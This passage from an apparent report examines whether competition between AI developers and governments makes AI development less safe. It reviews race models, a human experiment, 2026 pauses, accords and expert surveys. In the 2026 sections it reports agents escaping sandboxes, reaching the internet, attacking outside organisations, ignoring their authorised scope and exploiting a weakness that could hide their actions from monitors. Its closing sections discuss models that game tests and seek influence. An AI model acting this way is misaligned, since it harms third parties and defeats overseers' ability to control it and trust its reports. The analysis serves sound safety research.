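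When the prize is a very long way off, earnings from each round matter more, and safe players do well even at moderate levels of risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds that unsafe play also becomes less common when some players compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

### When shared danger slows a race

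A disaster that would hit every competitor gives a firm a reason to slow down only if slowing down makes the disaster less likely. Suppose powerful AI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 1, and a 40 per cent chance of working and earning the winner 1. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 0.2 by building it, so it would not build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, at the same risk, a firm that stays out expects to lose 0.6. Winning the race is therefore better than staying out by 0.4, and this difference would be the same if the loss from the disaster were a hundred times as large.

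Tan's *The Suicide Region* builds a model of the race between the United States and China around this cancellation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and doom is more likely if AGI arrives.

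The cancellation fails if a firm can reduce the danger by holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms are "pacing" when they move along the threshold together.

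A firm that slows from 1 to g gives up profit growth of α(1 − g), where α measures how strongly its profit depends on its own capability. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets back β(1 − g), where β measures how much the rival's progress hurts it. In the simplest case, the hazard λ (the rate at which disaster strikes) is the same everywhere above the threshold. If λ is below (α − β)(1 − g), the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and permanent pacing is not stable. If λ is above α(1 − g), a leader prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing is not stable.

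Between those values, both firms prefer pacing to racing, but both outcomes are stable. Racing is stable because the danger depends on the more capable firm, so if the two are level and one slows down alone, it loses ground without making anyone safer. Which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The table takes α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, but keeps the hazard constant. The units of time are arbitrary. Both firms start at the safety threshold, and the payoffs are multiples of a firm's initial profit per unit of time.

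| Hazard λ | Each firm's payoff if both pace | Each firm's payoff if both race | What is stable | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing | None |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Either | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Either | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing, but not all-out racing | No limit |

A shared danger can therefore restrain selfish firms, but only if it is large enough and they know that it is. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 will race even if the true value is 0.9. Restraint also depends on where the firms start. If the leader is far above the safety threshold, it races for ever, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. The firms in the model care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took some account of the harm to society would find it easier to pace.

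### Hidden capability

The last column of the table concerns secrecy. AI companies usually have unreleased models, so a firm may not know how capable its rival has become. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by letting each firm see the other's capability only after a fixed delay, when the new model comes into use. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too.

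When the hazard is 0.7, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is at most 0.20, long enough for a racing firm's own progress to raise its profits by about half. When the hazard is 0.9, pacing is sustainable even with a delay long enough for a racing firm's profits to more than triple, because cheating is more dangerous to the firm that cheats. Hidden capability therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

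This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous, but the two models differ in what firms learn and what they can do with it. A firm has a reason to cut precautions if it learns that a rival is nearly as capable, but a reason to keep its promise to slow down if it learns that the rival has kept the same promise, provided it would have found out otherwise. The second model is closer to the situation of real developers, who decide repeatedly how fast to go, though news that a rival is close behind could still alarm them.

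### How much of the speed comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate how much difference competition might make. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule sets the share of computing power they all devote to capability research to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 per cent.

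The slower path is so much safer because it gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. At the rate Gan assumes, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 per cent.

Companies go faster than the common rule because they are competing for a prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan finds that removing the competition first, before the second cause, closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk. The average over removing it first and removing it second is about 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

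The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model, not results. Gan takes them from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts the strength of the contest until racing companies choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research. We can therefore use the model to estimate what slowing down would achieve if competition made companies go this fast, but not to test whether it does.

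The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a rule for everyone. Requiring every company to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5, reduces the risk from racing only to 53.6 per cent. That result reflects an assumption that half of normal safety learning comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. If safety learning depended more on effort, devoting more computing power to it would reduce the risk further.

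### People in a race

The players in these models calculate perfectly or copy whoever is doing best. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with human players. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 completed it. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one anonymous competitor.

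In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

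Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The middle columns of the table show the average total earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, and the last column shows what participants did from the second round on.

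| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who are always safe earn over eight times as much as two who are always unsafe. Yet participants who played at that risk level chose Unsafe more than half the time. Their choice has some logic, because a single unsafe step is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, and in a nine-round race it carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The game rewards being slightly more reckless than the other player, which makes it a reasonable model of a close race.

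The results did not support either of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. People did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later.

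In analyses that the researchers had not planned, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their competitor had just done so. One version put the odds at about 2.4 times as high. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The results support a narrower claim than the title makes, which is that falling behind sometimes goes with unsafe development.

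Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. That would have required some people to play the same game alone. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a serious AI disaster would harm rivals and bystanders too.

Companies and governments also differ from strangers playing for a couple of pounds. They can talk to each other, sign agreements and send inspectors, and they have people whose job is to object to reckless decisions. They also compete for much larger prizes and may answer to impatient investors or frightened voters. It is hard to know which of these differences matters most. The finding that people respond to recklessness with recklessness is the most likely to apply to companies and governments too, because experiments with other repeated games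 have found similar tit-for-tat behaviour.

### From unsafe to non-reflective

These studies give some support to the idea that races make AI development less safe, but premise 5 is specifically about non-reflective optimisers. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster becomes more likely as a team skimps on precautions, without describing what kind of AI causes it. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster could be widespread damage to infrastructure from which society would eventually recover. The equations would apply equally well if a thief stole a poorly guarded model and used it to design a weapon, or if a confused system shut down a power grid by mistake.

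Gan's model comes closest to the danger this report considers. He interprets the hazard as misalignment and assumes that a more capable system is more likely to have unintended goals and better able to escape the control of the people running it. But the hazard is a number in the model, and the equations could stay the same if it represented theft instead.

How much a race raises the risk from non-reflective optimisers depends on which precautions a hurried developer drops. Suppose a race raises the total risk of disaster from 10 to 30 per cent, and such optimisers account for half of the original risk. If the developer cuts every precaution equally, the risk from these optimisers rises from 5 to 15 per cent. If it only neglects to protect its models from theft, that risk stays at 5 per cent, and all of the increase comes from theft.

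A race could lead companies to take less care in specifying objectives. A company training a programming agent can reward it whenever its code passes automatic tests, and can also pay experienced programmers to read the code. Using only the tests is faster, so a company in a hurry has a reason to rely on them, which widens the gap between what it rewards and what it wants. However, customers dislike agents that cheat, so competition also gives companies a reason to close part of the gap. Extra time spent on the reward would not solve the whole problem, because a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the agent that ran past the coin did. The company would also need time to find out what its system had learned.

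Weaker testing lets more dangerous optimisers through, even when training is unchanged. As an invented example, suppose 5 in every 100 new systems have a dangerous narrow objective, and testing catches 90 per cent of those. Then 0.5 in every 100 systems are both dangerous and undetected. If shorter tests catch only half, the figure rises to 2.5. If hurried work on objectives also doubles the number of dangerous systems, it rises to 5, ten times the original figure, because the effects of the two moderate cuts multiply.

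Deploying a faulty system earlier gives it more to damage and leaves less time to build tools for monitoring it. A system with a bad objective may do little harm in a sealed laboratory because, like a chess engine, it has little access to the outside world. It can do much more harm once it has access to customers' computers and bank accounts. But developers can't rely on late release alone, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

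A developer that cuts corners in all of these ways may still not produce a non-reflective optimiser. It might instead get a system with a hostile character, like the model that learned to write insecure code, or one too erratic to pursue anything for long. A non-reflective optimiser requires training that strongly rewards a few easily measured quantities, and a system with no other concern strong enough to stop it from pursuing them. Haste makes developers more likely to rely on easy measurements, and may also lead them to put less effort into teaching a model to object to harmful tasks, but none of these models or experiments tests either effect.

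Researchers could test this more directly by giving many teams the same task and budget, telling only some of them that they were racing another team, and counting how often the resulting agents cheated on their rewards or ignored instructions to stop. If the racing teams' agents did no worse, premise 5 would lose much of its support, though races might still cause accidents, thefts and misuse.

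## How developers and governments have behaved under competition

Developers and governments have been competing in public for several years. If the race models are right, a company with close rivals should weaken any promise that could slow it down, release its systems early and refuse to stop unless its rivals stop too. A government that fears losing its lead should resist new rules. There were examples of most of these behaviours in 2026, but two leading companies also stopped part of their work without waiting for their rivals.

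### A pledge that depends on rivals

The clearest support for the prediction is a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules about which precautions its models need. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

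The new condition has some justification, because a company that stops alone may give up its place to a less careful competitor. But if every company adopted it, none would pause when the leaders were level, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety. The policy was also voluntary both before and after the change, and Anthropic can revise it again.

There is weaker evidence that companies release systems under time pressure. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, it had named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework, and its report on the Hugging Face attack was eight days old. The company did not want to wait long. However, it kept the most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary users, and the dates alone do not show that it shortened any tests. To blame competition,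 we would need to know how long OpenAI would have waited without rivals.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

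OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

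The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, described several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

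These pauses count against the simplest version of the prediction, in which no company can stop while its rivals continue, but they were short. In Gan's scenario, racing companies have a 25 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. By Gan's figures, a month's delay would raise that to about 27 per cent, and an eleven-day delay would add less than one percentage point.

A selfish company might also have paused. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers can expect investigations and nervous customers, so it bears much of the damage itself. In Han and colleagues' model, players are more careful under those conditions, even if they want only to win.

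The pauses also came after the harm. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Pausing after an incident can prevent the next one, but it does not help if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. If one incident in 50 were catastrophic, a company that paused only after incidents would have an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within its first ten incidents, unless its repairs made the later ones rarer or less dangerous.

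OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of restraint. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted before any customer had the model, though commercial self-interest may explain part of the decision, since few businesses would pay for an agent that ignores its permissions. Holding back a release also does not protect against attacks during testing, like the one on Hugging Face.

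### Agreements without a speed limit

Some people in the industry have asked for a slowdown that applies to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. This commitment gives outsiders access to the companies but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Employees have also signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which does not bind their employers.

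It is hard to tell how sincere such appeals are, because a general slowdown could benefit a company that is already ahead. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. But a company that was worried about racing would also ask for a common rule, since stopping alone achieves much less.

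On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement on safety checks, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, partly to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee reads both sets of findings and makes the company fix any problems.

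The accord is one page long and has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, but the commitments were still voluntary when the signatories met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

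If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors about five and a half months after the attack on Hugging Face. That could matter a good deal, because the outside reviewers at OpenAI found weaknesses. But Gan applies his race model to the accord and concludes that the accord will not slow the race. The audits may lead companies to put more effort into safety, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

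The FTC has also opened an investigation into several AI companies, and a federal task force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about the beginning of February 2027 if counted from its announcement on 4 October. Liability could change companies' incentives more than the accord does, by making them pay for harm to others that they can now ignore.

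### Washington and Beijing

Governments have been less willing than companies to slow down. At a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said that people had to watch its bad elements. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called at the summit for the two countries to coordinate on preventing risks and keeping AI under human control. In the remarks that news organisations quoted, neither man proposed limiting how fast his own country develops AI, although Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented their positions as opposed.

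The American and Chinese governments nevertheless agreed at the end of September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the dialogue would meet by November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

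Bessent also said, after the Shenzhen meeting, that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written promise would leave open what counts as involvement, since an officer could approve every AI recommendation within two seconds without exercising much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

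None of these agreements limits speed or binds either country. An incident channel could still help if an AI system attacked a foreign network without orders, because the attacked government might otherwise take it for an act of war. The channel would not make such an accident less likely.

### How worried experts are

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

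One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems. It tied for the highest average severity. The table compares it with the other leading risks, first if organisations and governments add no new precautions, then if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic efforts |
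|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold for deaths, so the 16.6 per cent is not the chance that competition kills a million people. The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent.

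Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The results show some sign of this, since competitive dynamics did not make the top five when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Forecasting tournaments that set a much higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

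The fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent is proportionally the largest in the table, but the experts had to assume that companies and governments would make the effort. Competition is dangerous mainly because it may prevent that effort, so the result suggests that many experts think the problem is solvable, but not that anyone is likely to solve it. The survey also came before the incidents of 2026, and the definition of competitive dynamics covers every kind of unsafe system, not only optimisers with narrow goals.

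### Three dangers of a race between states

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a government that races risks losing to its rival, starting a war, or losing control of the AI it is racing to build.

The first risk is that a country that provokes a race might lose it, since at most one country can win.

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, which might tempt governments to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two countries could go to war, each believing it was stronger. A government might attack first if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A race would also add to tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a crisis there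 would be more likely to turn into a war.

They also give reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither is likely to attack the other over data centres that look harmless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Dead Hand system, also known as Perimeter, as a precedent for automated launch decisions, but the precedent is weaker than it appears because Podvig concluded that the system never operated fully automatically.

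The third risk bears on premise 5. An advanced AI is quicker to build without regard for safety, so a race leaves less time and money for safety research. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to study safety together. If officials think defeat would be as bad as extinction, they may accept a large chance of losing control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison of this view with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such officials have an enmity close to 1.

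Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely because only a country that was well ahead could give up some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes America could get far ahead without provoking an attack, and could then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the current administration. Companies' experience is also some evidence here. OpenAI did give up time for safety in 2026, but only weeks, and only after its agents had attacked someone.

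### Is there a race at all?

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that the United States and China are racing yet. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than during the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. American policy is also inconsistent, since Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips but has licensed Nvidia to sell it some powerful ones.

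The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story of a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat on purpose. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they have an interest in a story that makes regulation look unpatriotic.

This is a useful correction, but it applies much more to governments than to companies. American developers compete with each other for customers, investors and staff whatever China does, and Anthropic's condition about a significant lead would make sense even if China had no AI industry. A government can also compete in one area without racing for superintelligence. Liao says that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. That aim is narrower, but it could still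 lead them to rely on poorly tested systems.

Talk of a race can also create one. A Chinese official who hears American leaders promise "global AI dominance" may decide that China has to respond, and American officials can then cite the response as proof that they were right. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a false belief that the rival is racing can produce a real race. People who doubt that a race exists therefore have a practical reason to say so. If they are wrong about China, however, their reassurance could leave other countries unprepared.

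### Which lapses can we blame on competition?

A company in a race may have lapses that the race did not cause. The table sorts some events from the past two years by what is known about their causes.

| What happened | Known or likely cause | Evidence that competition was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | It did not want to stop when competitors were close | Strong, because the new condition refers to competitors |
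| The US government rejected binding international rules | It wants to keep its lead, and it believes that rules stifle innovation | Fairly strong, but the second reason would apply without a rival |
| OpenAI released Astra soon after serious incidents | Commercial haste, perhaps increased by rivals | Circumstantial |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Training that rewarded scores, and poor containment | Indirect at most |
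| An OpenAI research model reached the internet in September | A configuration error | None published |
| A flaw remained in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data | Nobody recognised that an earlier repair mattered for security | None |
| The US government lost many of its AI specialists in 2025 | General cuts to the federal workforce | None |

The flaw in Brotli is an example of ordinary ignorance and had nothing to do with competition between AI companies. OpenAI found during its September tests that attackers could use the flaw to run their own programs on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, but nobody then knew it was a security problem, and they did not release a new version. The job cuts even worked against the government's wish to win. Rendall and colleagues say the cuts removed most of the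 federal employees working on AI, including on its safety.

Commercial haste is harder to separate from competition, because a company with no rivals would still like to earn its money sooner. Gan's model offers one way to separate them. At the speed he assumes for racing companies, a month's delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 per cent on his scale. Ordinary impatience and each company's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others could justify refusing that delay only if the reduction were no more than 0.75 per cent. In the model, the remaining reluctance to delay must come from the contest for first place, but this result depends on the speed Gan assumed.

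Competition could also have contributed to some of the errors. A tired engineer with a deadline is more likely to misconfigure a network, and a company in a hurry may put off checking it. But people also misconfigure networks in hospitals and universities, which are not in a race. To find out how much haste contributed, investigators would need to know how much time the staff asked for, how much they got, and which checks they skipped. The auditors the companies have promised to hire could collect this information, although the published terms of the accord do not require them to.

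## Does competition favour systems that do not reflect?

Competition could make non-reflective optimisers more common even if every developer were careful. Companies copy and extend the systems that do well and retire the others, so after enough rounds the survivors may have traits that nobody chose. If reflecting on its goals slows a system down, selection might remove that reflection. But some people argue that selection would instead remove petty goals.

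### The conditions for selection

Natural selection can act on things without genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three. Developers build many different models, and customers adapt them to different jobs. A new model usually inherits data, code and training methods from an older one, even if its developer trains the network from scratch. Successful models attract more users and imitators. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers, which do not reproduce. Chrome took users from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's browser, Edge, now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

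An equation named after the geneticist George Price describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz]

Here z measures the trait, w is the number of successors a system has, and a bar marks an average. The covariance shows whether systems with more of the trait tend to have more successors. The last term covers changes in the trait between a system and its successors, including any that developers make on purpose.

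Even if selection favours systems that do not reflect, a modest amount of retraining can outweigh it. Suppose half of all systems stop when a task looks harmful and the other half never do. Those that stop have one successor each, and the others have 1.2 on average. Selection alone would reduce the share that stop from 50 to 45.5 per cent in one generation. But if developers retrained one in ten of the others' successors to stop, the share would rise to 50.9 per cent.

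The number of generations also matters. With the same advantage and no retraining, systems that never stop would need 26 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to a majority. At three generations a year, that would take almost nine years, giving people time to notice. Hendrycks expects generations to pass far faster if AI systems start to design their own successors, perhaps many in a few minutes.

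### Why unreflective systems might spread

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined human minds running as software that anyone could copy. Some spend part of their time on friendship, art and conversation, while others put everything into earning money and making more copies. If the hard workers earn more, they will come to make up nearly the whole population. Minds might also replace parts of themselves with cheaper standard modules until nothing conscious was left, though the economy could keep growing. Bostrom thought that only a singleton, a world order with a single authority at the top, could prevent this in the long run, by controlling which kinds of mind spread.

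*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares this kind of loss to Spiegelman's monster. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube. Shorter strands copied faster and took over. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. It no longer needed the parts that had helped it infect cells, because Spiegelman supplied everything required for copying.

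This is a good analogy for reflection, provided we remember that the result depended on conditions in the test tube. Judgement about ends could be useful to a system if it helped the system keep customers or avoid being shut down. If people protect and maintain a system whatever it does, that judgement may be a burden with no benefit to the system.

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken the constraints on AI agents. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its own agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. Other companies then copy the more successful agent. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, by which he means only that they help a system spread at others' expense. A lion that kills another male's cubs spreads its own genes without intending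 to. Hendrycks and colleagues even count an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

Having more options isn't always an advantage, though, because other people respond to them. Suppose an honest agent earns 10 on each of 100 contracts, or 1,000 in total. A dishonest one earns 12 per contract but gets no more work once someone catches it. If each contract carries a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the dishonest agent earns about 761 on average, but if the chance is 0.1 per cent, it earns about 1,142. Selection therefore favours weak constraints mainly where people rarely detect cheating, and a more capable agent may be better at hiding it.

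Selection can also happen during training. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that training tries a vast number of policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well once it understands its situation, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. It can't be distinguished by score from a policy whose only goal is to do the job.

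Christiano does not know how often training would find such policies. He worries partly because many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is much more specific. But training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right motives before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once established, influence-seeking would still be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. He thinks the same could happen in an economy of automated companies that engineers improve by trial and error.

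More recent work applies a similar idea to existing models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current systems write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like "fitness-seeking", which means being motivated mainly to do well in training and evaluations. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood Research, describes one type that wants developers to select it for use, even if it has to give up reward. This type is very close to Christiano's influence-seeker. The cheating is well documented, but the motives behind it are much less certain, and Redwood Research acknowledges that its analysis is speculative.

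### The cost of keeping a petty goal

The British philosopher Nick Land argues that selection works against systems that do not reflect. Survival, resources and greater ability start as means to other goals, but he thinks selection turns them into goals in themselves. He considers intelligence the most important because it improves all the others. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops this view. It accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality, but denies that such a petty goal is likely to last in a system that reflects, improves itself and has to compete.

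The argument relies on what the essay calls a compute penalty, which falls on a machine with a fixed goal such as making paperclips. "Paperclip" is a human concept for a bent piece of wire, so as the machine's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out which arrangements of matter still count. It must also reject changes to itself that would make it more effective but alter its goal. A rival that values general ability directly doesn't have to do either, so it should win a long competition.

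How long this takes depends on the size of the penalty, and the essay gives no figure for it. Suppose half of all systems have a petty goal, and the goal reduces the number of their successors by a fixed percentage in each generation. If the penalty is 10 per cent, their share falls to 1 per cent after 44 generations. The same fall takes 458 generations if the penalty is 1 per cent, and about 4.6 billion if it is one part in a billion.

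Translating the concept of a paperclip into a new physics would probably take little work. Physicists have revised their account of what cows are made of several times, and farmers still count cattle in the usual way. A machine could likewise work out what a paperclip is in its new physics and store the answer. A system that valued intelligence would also have to define it, which looks harder than defining a paperclip. Such a system might also think more than was useful and lose to a rival that did only as much thinking as it needed to win.

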